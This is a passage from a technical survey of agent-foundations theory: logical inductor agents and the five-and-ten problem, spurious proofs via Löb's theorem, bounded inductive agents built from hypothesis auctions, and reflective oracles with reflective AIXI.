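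According to ARC's *Competing with sampling*, ARC then turned to a narrower goal, which in 2025 was to learn about a neural network's outputs more efficiently than by running the network on random inputs. Sampling is a natural standard because anyone can do it with a known amount of computation. It does badly on very rare events, which may never show up in the sample. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) describes tests of several methods for estimating the probability of such events on small language models with one to four layers.

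In May 2026, *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* gave a method for MLPs, a simple type of neural network. The method uses no samples and beats random sampling by a wide margin, both in theory and in experiments. It applies to wide networks with random weights, before any training. Logical induction lacks this kind of guarantee, which compares accuracy with the computation used for an actual calculation. But the result covers only a small class of calculations, while the general estimator that ARC described in 2022 would have to cover all of mathematics.

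### Whether an unreachable ideal is useful

Before logical induction appeared, the grant-maker Open Philanthropy asked twelve anonymous experts to assess three MIRI papers, including *Inductive Coherence*. Nate Soares, who co-wrote *Logical Induction*, quotes and answers their doubts in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews* (2016).

One reviewer thought that research should examine whether a fixed system behaves reasonably, rather than how it behaves in the long run. The reviewer's example of useful research was the work on Q-learning, a popular method by which programs learn the value of actions from experience. Researchers found that Q-learning systematically overestimates those values, and a modified version corrected the error and performed better. The reviewer also warned that a system with the property in *Inductive Coherence* could be dangerous when its computing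 power is finite, because it could have the property and still be certain of something unproved, as long as more computing would eventually correct it. The warning also applies to logical inductors, because they are closed under finite perturbations.

Soares agreed that research on fixed systems was worthwhile, but expected machine learning researchers to do it without MIRI's help. He thought a more basic problem was that no existing theory described good reasoning about long computations, even in principle. When another reviewer objected to algorithms that take exponential time, he replied that the existing ideals were uncomputable, so a computable one was progress. A third reviewer expected real agents to use heuristics rather than prove theorems. Soares answered that a heuristic probably won't work well if it approximates something that would itself fail.

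That last answer is a good reason to look for ideals that don't break down when they reason about themselves, but a weaker reason to think that approximating a given ideal will produce good results. An engineer can't use the logical induction criterion to choose between two approximations, because either one could be the beginning of a logical inductor.

Abram Demski, co-author of *Embedded Agency*, defends the theory as a source of understanding. People seem able to estimate how likely an unproved mathematical statement is, but attempts to model this ability tend to produce infeasible algorithms such as LIA. Demski accepts that people must be doing something else, still unexplained. But he thinks the theory clarified what it means to make such estimates well, and it showed him how to reason with partial models of the world instead of complete ones. He also thinks practice on computations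 can help an agent act. For example, an agent may have enough experience to work out the rules of chess but not enough to play well. By testing ways of reasoning on calculations it can finish, it could learn to judge positions it can't fully analyze.

Vanessa Kosoy, who developed the theory of optimal polynomial-time estimators, accepts that learning about computations could be useful but objects to the role of logic. She starts from an agent's regret, the reward it loses compared with the best available policy. Prediction has a clear place in such a theory because algorithms with proven limits on regret use it. She has seen no comparable demonstration for logic. An agent never runs a program for more than a short time, and she expects theories in which it proves theorems about longer runs to be either intractable or no better than a simpler theory without logic. To study agents that can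 read each other's source code, for example, she would let a population of them play many games and learn from the results.

Kosoy nevertheless credits logical induction with moving her toward hypotheses that describe only part of the world. She and Demski both value small, partial models, and LIA's traders are models of this kind. They disagree about whether a theory of bounded reasoning also needs to cover beliefs about arbitrary mathematical sentences. Her demand for a link to reward is reasonable for a theory of agents, and logical induction alone doesn't meet it.

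## From beliefs to choices: logical inductor agents and bounded inductive agents

The obvious way to turn a logical inductor into an agent is to have it choose the action with the highest expected utility, calculated from the inductor's prices. Such an agent could compare actions whose results depend on computations it can't finish in time, such as working out what another program will do. *Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians, discusses programs that cooperate with another program only if they can prove, within fixed resource limits, that it will cooperate too. Instead of requiring a proof, an agent based on a logical inductor would use the probability it assigns to the other program cooperating.

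But to choose well, an agent needs sensible beliefs about the actions it doesn't take, and the theorems about logical inductors hardly constrain those.

### Five dollars or ten

An agent can take a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill, and it cares only about money. The five gives it a utility of 0.5 and the ten a utility of 1. On day $n$ it consults a logical inductor and follows the rule

$$A_n=\begin{cases}5 & \text{if } \mathbb{E}_n(U_n\mid A_n=5)>\mathbb{E}_n(U_n\mid A_n=10)\\ 10 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

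Here $A_n$ is the bill the agent takes on day $n$, $U_n$ is its utility, and the inductor's conditional prices supply the two expected values. The agent is a program, so "the agent takes the ten on day $n$" is a statement of arithmetic, which the deductive process eventually proves or disproves. Garrabrant showed in 2017 that with some logical inductors, this agent takes the five every day.

In his construction, one trader starts with most of the money in the market. It bets, correctly, that taking the five yields 0.5. It also bets that taking the ten yields about 0, using contracts that are void if the agent doesn't take the ten. The agent compares 0.5 with 0 and takes the five. This voids the contracts about the ten, so the trader loses nothing and makes the same bets the next day.

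No other trader can make enough money by correcting the mistake. Suppose a share of "the agent takes the ten" costs a millionth of a dollar, and a share of "the agent takes the ten and gets a utility of 1" costs a billionth. The ratio of these prices implies a 0.1 percent chance that taking the ten yields a utility of 1, though the correct probability is 100 percent. But both shares are worthless once the agent takes the five, so a trader can gain at most a millionth of a dollar per share from the error. If the prices shrink fast enough from day to day, each trader's gains stay finite, which the logical induction criterion allows.

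The theorem about relations between sentences does not help here. It makes the prices of the two sentences converge, but their ratio can still be wrong if both prices go to zero. An error of 0.1 cents changes a conditional probability by one percentage point if the sentence about the action is priced at 10 cents, and by up to 100 points if it is priced at 0.1 cents.

A stricter inductor would pass this test. If its prices obeyed the rules for "and", "or" and "not" every day, and everything proved so far were priced at a dollar, the ratio would have to be 1, because "if the agent takes the ten, its utility is 1" is easy to prove. This works only when the agent can prove what each action leads to. An agent that has to learn this from experience has no experience of the actions it never takes.

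### Reasoning from a false premise

The same problem affects agents that rely on proofs alone. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that knows its own source code and searches for proofs about how much money it would get by taking each bill. It takes the five if it finds a proof that this would get it more than taking the ten, and otherwise it takes the ten. If the agent searches for long enough, it always finds such a proof, even though one would expect none to exist.

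Let $P$ be the sentence "if the agent takes the five, it gets 5, and if it takes the ten, it gets 0". The argument goes as follows:

- If $P$ has a proof, the agent finds it and takes the five.
- The first half of $P$ is then true, because the agent does get 5.
- The second half is true as well, because the agent doesn't take the ten, and in classical logic a false statement implies anything.
- A proof of $P$ would therefore make $P$ true, and the agent's axioms are strong enough to prove this.

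A theorem by the logician Martin Löb now applies. With $\Box P$ for "$P$ is provable", it states that

$$\Box(\Box P\to P)\to\Box P$$

If the axioms prove that a proof of $P$ would make $P$ true, they prove $P$. So a proof of $P$ exists, and the agent finds it and takes the five.

An agent could instead act on the shortest proof of how much it would get by taking each bill. In this simple world it would take the ten, because the honest proof is very short. But as the world gets harder to predict, the honest proof gets longer and the spurious proof hardly changes in length, so in a complicated world the agent would find the spurious proof first.

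A counterpossible is a philosopher's term for a claim about what would follow from something impossible. On the standard account, "if A had happened, B would have happened" is true if B holds in the possible worlds most similar to ours in which A happens. If arithmetic determines what the agent does, there is no possible world in which it does something else. Every claim about what would happen if it took the other action is then true, including both that the action would bring 0 and that it would bring 10.

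A logical inductor does somewhat better, because a false sentence can have a substantial price until someone refutes it. For example, an inductor might assign a price near 10 cents to the claim that a certain digit of π, too remote to compute, is a 7. Conditional on that claim, it will be almost certain that the digit is odd. Its conditional judgments become unreliable only when the price of the premise approaches zero, but this happens when the premise is that the agent takes an action it has learned it won't take.

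Demski nevertheless defends conditional beliefs as the right guide to action. In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, he argues that he can make a Dutch book against any agent if what it expects an action to cause differs from what it expects given that it takes the action. He also takes seriously a counterexample, Troll Bridge, in which a troll will blow up a bridge if the agent crosses it while the agent's reasoning is inconsistent. Suppose the agent could prove that crossing leads to an explosion. It would then cross only if its reasoning were inconsistent, in which case the troll would blow up the bridge. By Löb's theorem, the agent can therefore prove that crossing leads to an explosion, so it never crosses, even though the bridge is safe. Demski sees possible ways out, one of which treats the two kinds of expectation as distinct but still requires their values to be equal.

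### Forced exploration

Making the agent slightly uncertain about its own actions doesn't fix the problem. Demski and Garrabrant imagine a robot that always turns left because it believes it would turn right only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits, in which case many other things would go wrong too. The robot never sees evidence against this belief, because it never turns right when its circuits are working.

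The usual remedy is to make the agent try every action. If the inductor gives an action a probability below some small number $\varepsilon$, say 1 percent, the agent takes that action. Otherwise it compares expected utilities as before. "The agent takes the ten" now becomes true whenever its price falls too low, like the sentence about its own price in the theory of logical induction. Even an agent that prefers the five will take the ten on about 1 percent of days, and it can't foresee which ones. The contracts about the ten then come due, and the rich trader loses money on them. In the long run the agent takes the ten on all but about 1 percent of days.

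One drawback is that the agent has to explore even its worst options. If $\varepsilon$ is 1 percent and every decision includes a ruinous option, an agent that makes a thousand decisions a day would choose a ruinous option about ten times a day.

A more basic flaw is that exploration only shows what happens when the agent does something unexpected. Demski and Garrabrant give the example of someone applying to be a security guard, whose interviewer is an excellent judge of character. A single theft, committed as a random experiment, might benefit the applicant because the interviewer could not have foreseen it, but an interviewer who detected a settled willingness to steal would not hire them.

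Garrabrant built the same flaw into the choice between the two bills. Besides the bill, the agent now receives 100 dollars times the probability that its own inductor gives to its taking the five. With 1 percent exploration, its income in dollars is:

| The agent's habit | Income if it takes the five today | Income if it takes the ten today |
|---|---|---|
| Usually takes the five | 5 + 99 = 104 | 10 + 99 = 109 |
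| Usually takes the ten | 5 + 1 = 6 | 10 + 1 = 11 |

The inductor has no information about whether the agent is about to explore, so its prediction is the same whether or not the agent explores. The agent therefore finds that taking the ten earns 5 dollars more than taking the five, whichever it usually takes. It learns to take the ten and earns about 11 dollars a day, although it would have earned about 104 if it had habitually taken the five.

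This is a version of Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor rewards people it expects to turn down a smaller sum, but here the predictor knows no more than the agent. Benson-Tilsen's *Training Garrabrant inductors to predict counterfactuals* proposes that the agent learn from what earlier agents in the series did and what various traders predicted.

### Deferring to an earlier self

Garrabrant's other obstacle concerns plans that stop looking attractive once the agent learns more. In the example, the agent learns the result of a coin toss that a very powerful predictor doesn't know. On heads, the agent receives the bill it takes plus 100 dollars times the probability the predictor assigns to the agent taking the five-dollar bill on tails. On tails, it receives only the bill it takes.

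The best plan is to take the ten on heads and the five on tails. This earns 110 dollars on heads and 5 on tails, or 57.50 on average. But an agent that has seen tails gains nothing by taking the five instead of the ten, and one that has seen heads can no longer affect what it would have done on tails. An agent that maximizes expected utility after the toss takes the ten both times and earns 10 dollars. People who keep secrets face the same problem, because if they refuse to answer questions only when they have something to hide, refusing reveals that they are hiding something.

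Before the toss, the agent would like to bind itself to the better plan, so it has reason to replace its decision rule. Updateless decision theory builds in that commitment by choosing a whole plan using the beliefs the agent held before it saw the evidence. An ideal Bayesian can always go back to its prior, but a logical inductor's early beliefs are a short list of prices, some of them absurd, that leaves out most later questions. Garrabrant had tried *Universal Inductors*, which on each day hold a full probability distribution over infinite strings of bits, but found that they did not solve the problem.

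Another attempt is *UDT1.01* (Diffractor, 2024), a series of posts on updateless decision theory for agents with limited computing power. In the example from *UDT1.01 Logical Inductors and Implicit Beliefs*, a stranger asks you for 10 dollars because the trillionth digit of π is even. Before learning the digit, the stranger had decided to ask for the money if it was even, and to give you 100 dollars if it was odd and you would have paid in the even case. Before computing the digit, you would have given each case a probability of one half, and so valued the policy of paying at half of 100 dollars minus half of 10, or 45 dollars. To follow that policy now, you have to know what your earlier self would have thought about a digit it had never considered.

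The earlier self in Diffractor's proposal is therefore a procedure that answers questions, with thinking time proportional to the length of the question. That is too little time to compute a distant digit of π but enough to see whether a number written out in full is even, so you would refuse to pay if the bet were about whether such a number is even. In an ordinary logical inductor, any price can depend on any other, so no price can be worked out alone. Diffractor groups the sentences by length. Traders move with their money from shorter sentences to longer ones and see only the prices of sentences of the current length or shorter, so each price can be calculated in a finite number of steps.

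This looks like progress on a narrow question, but Diffractor reports getting lost in further technical difficulties. *UDT1.01 Essential Miscellanea* also describes an opposing tendency. Under some assumptions, logical inductors come to believe that it is better to think longer before deciding.

An agent may want to replace its own decision rule. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) looks for conditions under which agents keep their properties over time, and sketches basic results for agents that maximize expected utility under several versions of updateless decision theory.

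### Hypotheses that make promises

In *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023) present a theory that doesn't use beliefs about untaken actions. Their agent faces a long series of decisions and has to learn from them. They don't try to say how best to spend ten hours of computing on a single problem, which they think no theory can do.

In round $t$ the agent sees a finite set of options, picks one, and receives a reward $r_t$ between 0 and 1. The theory does not refer to the rewards the other options would have given. The agent also states an estimate $\alpha^e_t$ of the reward it will get. A hypothesis $h$ is a rule that recommends an option in each round and promises a reward $h^e_t$. The set of hypotheses could be all programs that run within some time limit, or all neural networks with three layers.

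A boundedly rational inductive agent (BRIA) has to meet two conditions. It must not overestimate its rewards on average in the long run. This means that for every margin $\varepsilon>0$, the average

$$\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\bigl(\alpha^e_t-r_t\bigr)$$

eventually stays below $\varepsilon$. It must also have a reason for ignoring any hypothesis that keeps promising more than the agent's own estimate. The only way to get one is to follow the hypothesis's recommendation in some set of rounds $M$ and keep a record of the results:

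$$\sum_{t\in M,\ t\le T}\bigl(r_t-h^e_t\bigr)$$

If the hypothesis promises more than the agent's estimate in infinitely many rounds, this record must fall toward minus infinity over those rounds.

Each condition is weak on its own. For example, an agent that always estimates zero never overestimates, whatever it chooses. When both hold, the agent's estimates must rise to at least the level promised by any hypothesis whose promised rewards are borne out, and the agent must then earn rewards that match its estimates.

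Here, the agent cannot keep the bad belief about the ten-dollar bill indefinitely. A hypothesis that recommends taking the ten and promises a reward of 1 is right in every test, so its record never drops below zero. The agent can ignore it only finitely many times. After that, the agent's estimate is always 1, and its average reward has to approach 1.

The theory also handles a choice in which logical omniscience leads to a contradiction. The first option gives a reward of 0.5, and the second gives 1 if the agent's program picks the first option and 0 otherwise. An agent that knew every logical fact would know which option it was going to pick, and would then prefer the other. A BRIA gets 0 whenever it picks the second option, while a hypothesis that recommends the first and predicts a reward of 0.5 is always right. The BRIA therefore learns to pick the first option in almost every round.

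Without the promises, an agent that followed whichever rule had earned the most per test could favor a worse rule, as Oesterheld and colleagues explain. Suppose some rounds offer a choice between rewards of 0.3 and 0.4, and others between 0.6 and 0.9. One rule always takes the larger reward. Another takes the smaller reward whenever it is above one half. If the agent happens to test the better rule only in the low-reward rounds and the worse rule only in the high-reward ones, their averages are 0.4 and 0.6, so the agent follows the worse rule. With promises, the better rule can promise 0.9 in the high-reward rounds, and the agent can't keep ignoring that promise without testing the rule there.

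### An auction between hypotheses

Oesterheld and colleagues construct a BRIA by running an auction in every round. Each hypothesis has an account that starts at zero, and it bids the reward it promises or its whole account, whichever is smaller. The agent follows the highest bidder's recommendation and uses the bid as its own estimate. The winner pays its bid and receives the reward. Hypothesis number $i$ also gets an allowance in every round $n$, for example

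$$A(n,i)=\frac{1}{n\,i^2}$$

Each hypothesis's allowances add up to infinity, so every hypothesis eventually has enough money to be tested. The total allowance paid out per round shrinks to zero, so the money available to cover broken promises does too.

Accounts never go below zero, so only allowances can pay for overestimates. With this formula, the allowances for the first 1,000 rounds total about 12.3, so the agent's estimates over those rounds can exceed its rewards by at most about 0.0123 per round on average. The auction also gives reasons to ignore hypotheses. A hypothesis that promises more than the winning bid and still doesn't win must be short of money. If this keeps happening, it has lost its whole allowance, which grows without limit, by promising more than it delivered.

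Testing every hypothesis can take a very long time. If other hypotheses reliably bid 0.5, the tenth hypothesis needs more than $10^{21}$ rounds to accumulate enough allowance to match them. An allowance of $1/(\sqrt n\,i^2)$ also meets the requirements and reduces the wait to about 660 rounds, but it raises the bound on average overestimation in the first 1,000 rounds from 0.012 to about 0.10. An agent that tests everything early gives more money to nonsense hypotheses and spends more time following them, a trade-off Oesterheld describes in an interview with Filan (2023).

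The auction does have a computable deadline, which a logical inductor lacks. A hypothesis that always keeps its promises never loses money, so its account is at least the sum of its allowances. Once the account reaches 1, the agent's estimate can never again be lower than that hypothesis's promise. With the larger allowance, this happens within about 2,600 rounds for the tenth hypothesis. But the deadline grows with the fourth power of the hypothesis's position on the list, and for the millionth it is about $10^{23}$ rounds.

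The auction takes little computation because it only picks the largest of a few numbers, whereas LIA has to search for prices at which a whole market balances. If every hypothesis runs in time proportional to some function $g(t)$, the agent needs time proportional to $g(t)\,q(t)$, where $q$ can grow arbitrarily slowly. The agent keeps the number of hypotheses small by admitting them gradually. If the number admitted by round $t$ is $\log_2\log_2 t$, the tenth one joins in round $2^{1024}$, or about $10^{308}$, so the low running time means little by itself.

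The extra factor $q$ can't be removed completely. If the agent were as fast as its hypotheses, one of them could compute the agent's choice, recommend something else and promise a reward of 1. The agent would never test that hypothesis, and so would not be a BRIA. Like AIXI and LIA, the agent is too slow to belong to the class of programs it considers, though by a much smaller margin.

Oesterheld and colleagues compare their approach with Stuart Russell's bounded optimality, a standard met by the best program that a given machine can run. That program is generally hard to find. A BRIA is easy to construct, but the BRIA criterion only requires good behavior in the long run.

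### What the agent learns to choose

One theorem covers options that are easy to value. Suppose that in every round some option pays at least $L_t$ if the agent takes it, and an efficient program can find the option and compute $L_t$. Then, in the long run, the agent's average reward is at least the average of the $L_t$. So nobody can keep extracting money from the agent with offers it could decline.

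A similar theorem covers options whose payoffs are pseudorandom for a reasoner with the agent's computing power. If such an option has a payoff of $\mu_t$ on average, the agent learns to get at least $\mu_t$ on average.

Suppose that in round $t$ the agent can take a sure reward $x_t$ or bet on the $2^t$-th binary digit of π. The bet pays 1 if the digit is 1 and 0 otherwise. The sure reward alternates between 0.3 and 0.7. If the agent cannot predict the digits, the bet is worth 0.5 on average.

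Three hypotheses show how the auction deals with this. The first recommends the sure reward and promises exactly that amount. The second and third both recommend the bet, but the second promises 0.49 and the third promises 0.9. The third wins at first whenever it has the money, but it loses 0.4 per round on average when it pays its full promise, so it soon depends on its allowance. The second usually wins when the sure reward is 0.3, paying 0.49 and getting back 0.5 on average, and the first usually wins when the sure reward is 0.7.

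The agent's average reward approaches $(0.5+0.7)/2=0.6$. Always betting or always taking the sure reward would earn an average of 0.5. To reach 0.6, the agent must bet in almost all of the rounds where the sure reward is 0.3 and in almost none of the others.

These theorems resemble regret results for bandit problems, where an agent repeatedly chooses among options with unknown payoffs. Regret is the difference between what the agent earned and what the best alternative would have earned with the payoffs held fixed. Oesterheld and colleagues object to holding payoffs fixed when they depend on a prediction of the agent's choice. In their example, the agent picks option A with probability $p$. A pays $1/4+p/2$, and B pays $p/4$ more than A. An agent that always picks A earns 0.75 and has a regret of 0.25, because B would have paid 1. An agent that always picks B has no regret but earns only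 0.25, so minimizing regret leaves the agent with a third of what it could have earned.

A BRIA learns to pick A, because a hypothesis that recommends A and promises a reward of 0.75 is always right. This depends on the predictor also foreseeing the test rounds. If the predictor relied only on the agent's habits, tests would mislead the agent just as random exploration does. The objection also seems to apply less to Kosoy's kind of regret, which compares whole policies and so could account for how a policy changes the predictions.

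### Two agents playing each other

When two BRIAs play a game, each is part of the other's decision problem. In a prisoner's dilemma, for example, each player might get 0.8 if both cooperate and 0.2 if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 1 and the other gets 0, so defecting guarantees at least 0.2.

Oesterheld and colleagues prove what they call a folk theorem. If a pattern of joint play gives each player more than it can guarantee itself with a fixed move (here 0.2), then some pair of BRIAs will play as close to that pattern as one likes in the long run. Conversely, no BRIA with a reasonable set of hypotheses averages less than its guaranteed amount in the long run. BRIAs can therefore cooperate steadily in the prisoner's dilemma, where standard theories of learning in games lead to defection.

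The proof constructs the agents. Both always estimate 0.5. In nine rounds out of ten, for example, they cooperate and test no hypotheses. In the other rounds, which the hypotheses cannot predict, one agent tests hypotheses that promise more than 0.5 while the other agent defects. A hypothesis that recommends defecting and promises 0.9 gets only 0.2 in such a test. Its record falls by 0.7 each time, so the agent has a reason to keep ignoring it.

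In the folk theorems for repeated games, players cooperate because they fear later punishment. Oesterheld and colleagues note that their own folk theorem is unrelated, because a BRIA cares only about the reward in the current round. Their agents cooperate because defection does badly whenever they test it.

The theorem shows that the criterion permits cooperation, which is much weaker than showing that agents will learn it. The construction arranges both agents' test rounds so that defection looks bad. Oesterheld told Filan that the agents in his experiments generally learned to defect, though their hypotheses were fairly simple. Exact copies would learn to cooperate, but this can fail if a hypothesis's choices depend on something that differs between the copies, such as a pixel in what each one sees. He was unsure whether agents could learn to cooperate without being fine-tuned to match.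 The criterion permits far more outcomes than the equilibria that agents with reflective oracles reach.

### What it costs to learn by acting

A BRIA doesn't assign probabilities to sentences. If asked each round for the highest price it would pay for a bet that returns a dollar if a coin lands heads, it would learn to answer 50 cents in almost every round. But it would also have to test hypotheses that recommend other answers, so it would give every possible answer infinitely often, whereas a logical inductor's prices converge. A BRIA's answers to related questions also need not be consistent with each other, and Oesterheld and colleagues leave open whether a modified criterion could ensure this. They conjecture that one could build a BRIA from a logical inductor that explores pseudorandomly.

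Oesterheld attributes much of the difference to what testing a hypothesis requires. You can check whether someone's predictions come true without relying on them, but if that person advises you to exercise more and you don't, you never find out whether the advice was right. A logical inductor can test a new trader by letting it bet a tiny sum, which hardly affects the inductor's beliefs. A BRIA has to follow a hypothesis's recommendation in an actual decision, sometimes when that hypothesis has done terribly so far.

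A BRIA also ignores how its choices affect later rewards. If a blue box gives a high reward now but lowers the rewards for the next 1,000 rounds, a BRIA learns to take the blue box. Oesterheld outlines an extension in which hypotheses bid on the discounted total of later rewards, and the agent pays the winner gradually as the rewards arrive. But a hypothesis with a good plan for the next 100 steps would have to bid cautiously, because a bad hypothesis might win the auction at step 50 and ruin the plan. He thinks the extension probably works, with complications, but has not analyzed it in detail.

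Even that extension would not make exploration safe for a robot with an anvil. The theory assumes that another round always follows and that a reward of 0 is the worst that can happen. If an efficient hypothesis keeps recommending that the robot drop the anvil on its own computer and promising a reward of 1, the robot must either expect a reward of 1 anyway or eventually test the hypothesis.

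## Reflective oracles and an AIXI that can model its equals

AIXI, logical inductors and BRIAs are all harder to compute than the hypotheses or traders they consider. This matters most when a reasoner has to predict another reasoner as powerful as itself, because its hypotheses then leave out part of the world. Reflective oracles are a mathematical device that removes this obstacle for agents with unlimited computing power. A program can query a reflective oracle about what other programs will do, even when those programs can make the same kind of query about it.

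### The grain of truth problem

Suppose two AIXI agents repeatedly play matching pennies. In each round, both choose heads or tails. The first agent wins if the choices match, and the second wins if they differ. Neither agent is among the other's hypotheses, so neither is guaranteed to learn to predict the other. Adding AIXI to the set of hypotheses wouldn't solve the problem, because an agent that used the larger set would be harder to compute than AIXI, and an equal opponent would again be missing from its hypotheses.

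Letting the players read each other's source code doesn't help. The first player could run the second's program to see what it will choose, but if the second does the same, both run forever. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015) point out in *Reflective Oracles* that even a halting oracle, an imaginary device that determines whether any ordinary program ever stops, is not enough. A player with a halting oracle can predict ordinary programs, but not another player that also has one.

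Classical game theory avoids the regress by assuming that the players are in a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. In matching pennies, the only Nash equilibrium is for both players to choose at random with equal probability. The game theorists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved in 1993 that players of a repeated game can learn to play close to an equilibrium. Each player has to update its beliefs by Bayes' rule, choose the best strategy given those beliefs, and start with a positive probability for the strategies the others actually use. This last condition is called the grain of truth.

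Meeting the condition requires a class of strategies that contains the best response to any reasonable beliefs about the class. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) describes a small example for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each strategy in the class cooperates until some round $t$ or until the opponent defects, then defects forever. Whatever a player believes about its opponent's $t$, its best response is also in the class. Two such players either cooperate forever or both defect from some round on. But if the class also includes tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's last move, some best responses fall outside it. For more than twenty years, researchers knew only of small classes that worked, and several published theorems suggested that no rich class could work.

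### An oracle that answers questions about its own users

A reflective oracle answers questions about machines that flip coins and can consult the same oracle. In Leike and colleagues' version, a query $(T,x,p)$ consists of a machine $T$, an input $x$ and a threshold $p$, which is a fraction between 0 and 1. It asks whether $T$ outputs 1 on input $x$ with a probability greater than $p$. Let $\lambda_T^O(1\mid x)$ be the probability that $T$ outputs 1 when it can consult the oracle $O$, and $\lambda_T^O(0\mid x)$ the probability that it outputs 0. The oracle is reflective if its answers obey two rules:

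$$\lambda_T^O(1\mid x)>p\ \Rightarrow\ O \text{ answers } 1$$

$$\lambda_T^O(0\mid x)>1-p\ \Rightarrow\ O \text{ answers } 0$$

If neither rule applies, the oracle may give either answer or choose at random. Suppose a machine outputs 1 with probability 0.5, outputs 0 with probability 0.3, and otherwise runs forever. The oracle must answer 1 for every threshold $p$ below 0.5 and 0 for every threshold above 0.7. From 0.5 to 0.7 its answer is unconstrained, because the machine's endless runs could count toward either output. If a machine always halts with a 0 or a 1, the oracle's answer is unconstrained only when $p$ is exactly the probability of a 1.

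This small freedom is enough to avoid contradictions. Consider a machine that queries the oracle about whether the machine itself will output 1 with probability greater than one half, then outputs the opposite of the oracle's answer. Such a machine can exist because a program can contain a description of itself. Let $a$ be the probability that the oracle answers 1, so the machine outputs 1 with probability $1-a$.

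- If $a$ is less than 1/2, the machine outputs 1 more than half the time. The oracle must then always answer 1, which makes $a$ equal to 1.
- If $a$ is more than 1/2, the machine outputs 1 less than half the time. The oracle must then always answer 0, which makes $a$ equal to 0.
- If $a$ is exactly 1/2, the machine outputs 1 exactly half the time, and the oracle may answer at random.

Only the last case is consistent, so every reflective oracle answers this query with a fair coin flip. If the machine's query uses a threshold of 0.8 instead, the oracle must answer 1 with probability 0.2, and the machine outputs 1 with probability 0.8. A logical inductor's price for a sentence about its own price similarly approaches the threshold, but with a reflective oracle the machine's probability of outputting 1 equals the threshold exactly.

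A machine can use the oracle to estimate another machine's output probability by starting with a threshold of one half and halving the range with each query. Ten queries narrow the range to about a thousandth. If a threshold equals the true probability, the oracle's answer may be random, but the search still converges to the right value. A machine cannot confirm with finitely many queries that a probability is exactly one half, so it cannot learn its own probability precisely enough to contradict it.

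### Why such an oracle exists

The paradox for a single machine is easy to resolve by hand, but the oracle has to answer infinitely many queries about machines, and the answer to one query can depend on the answers to others. Fallenstein and colleagues used a fixed-point theorem to prove that a consistent set of answers exists.

They describe a candidate oracle with two lists of numbers. The first gives, for each query, the probability $a(T,p)$ that the oracle answers 1. (The input can be written into the machine.) The second gives, for each machine, a value $v(T)$, which stands for the probability that $T$ outputs 1. The proof treats a machine that is partway through a computation as a machine in its own right. An update rule then turns one pair of lists into another. For the answers, the rule is

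$$a'(T,p)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } v(T)>p\\ \text{any number from 0 to 1} & \text{if } v(T)=p\\ 0 & \text{if } v(T)<p\end{cases}$$

The new value $v'(T)$ depends only on what $T$ does in its next step:

- If $T$ halts with output 0 or 1, $v'(T)$ is that output.
- If $T$ takes an ordinary step, $v'(T)$ is the old value of the state it reaches.
- If $T$ flips a coin, $v'(T)$ is the average of the old values of the two states it might reach, weighted by their probabilities.
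- If $T$ consults the oracle, $v'(T)$ is a similar average, weighted by the probability that the oracle answers 1 to that query.

A fixed point is a pair of lists that the rule allows to stay the same. At a fixed point, we can work out $v(T)$ by following $T$ for any number of steps. Runs that have ended in a 1 count as 1, runs that have ended in a 0 count as 0, and unfinished runs count as something in between. So $v(T)$ is at least the probability that $T$ outputs 1, and at most 1 minus the probability that it outputs 0. The answers therefore obey both rules for a reflective oracle.

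The required answer jumps from 0 to 1 as $v(T)$ passes $p$, so Brouwer's theorem does not apply here. Logical induction rules out such jumps by requiring traders to be continuous. Fallenstein and colleagues keep the jump and use Kakutani's theorem, which covers rules that allow a set of results. At $v(T)=p$, every answer from 0 to 1 is allowed, which closes the gap. Because the lists are infinite, the proof needs the infinite-dimensional version of the theorem that Ky Fan published in 1952.

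The proof also gives each machine $T$ a single cutoff $v(T)$. The oracle answers 1 below the cutoff and 0 above it. In the example with the endless runs, the cutoff lies between 0.5 and 0.7. The oracle in effect divides the missing probability between the two outputs, in the same way for every machine that queries it.

### Reflective Solomonoff induction and reflective AIXI

*Reflective Variants of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI* (Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor, 2015) uses the oracle to build versions of both that can consider reasoners as powerful as themselves. The construction needs predictions about long strings, but the oracle answers questions about a single bit. *Single bit reflective oracles are enough* explains that each hypothesis can be a machine that reads the bits so far and outputs only the next one. The oracle then supplies the probability of that bit, and multiplying the probabilities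 of successive bits gives the probability of any longer string.

As in Solomonoff induction, the predictor is a mixture of all these machines, with more weight on shorter ones. Solomonoff's mixture $M$ is not one of the programs it mixes, because no program can compute it. The reflective mixture includes every machine that can use the oracle, and one such machine can compute it, so it is one of its own hypotheses. The oracle's treatment of endless runs matters here because it makes every machine on the list a source of bits whose probabilities add up to one.

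In reflective AIXI, the hypotheses also read the agent's actions, and they output observations and rewards. Leike and colleagues define the class of environments as all those that a coin-flipping machine with a given reflective oracle can generate, with the oracle supplying the output when a run never halts. The class contains every environment whose probabilities a program can compute, as well as environments that include other agents using the oracle.

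The agent must then choose an action. Suppose it has two, α and β, and that $V(\alpha)$ and $V(\beta)$ are the rewards it can expect after each, on a scale from 0 to 1. It describes to the oracle a machine $E$ that outputs 1 with probability

$$\tfrac12\bigl(V(\alpha)-V(\beta)+1\bigr)$$

and asks whether this probability is greater than one half. If α is worth 0.7 and β is worth 0.4, $E$ outputs 1 with probability 0.65, so the oracle answers 1 and the agent takes α. If the actions are worth the same, the oracle may answer at random, and either choice is fine. An agent with more actions compares each one with the best so far.

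In a single round of matching pennies, let $h_1$ and $h_2$ be the probabilities that the first and second players choose heads. Heads is worth $h_2$ to the first player and tails is worth $1-h_2$, so the machine in its oracle query outputs 1 with probability $h_2$. The machine in the second player's query outputs 1 with probability $1-h_1$. The oracle therefore makes the first player choose heads if $h_2$ is above one half, and makes the second choose tails if $h_1$ is above one half. The only consistent solution is $h_1=h_2=\tfrac12$. This is the game's Nash equilibrium, though neither program refers to that concept. The randomness comes from the oracle, not the players, because both queries are exactly at their thresholds.

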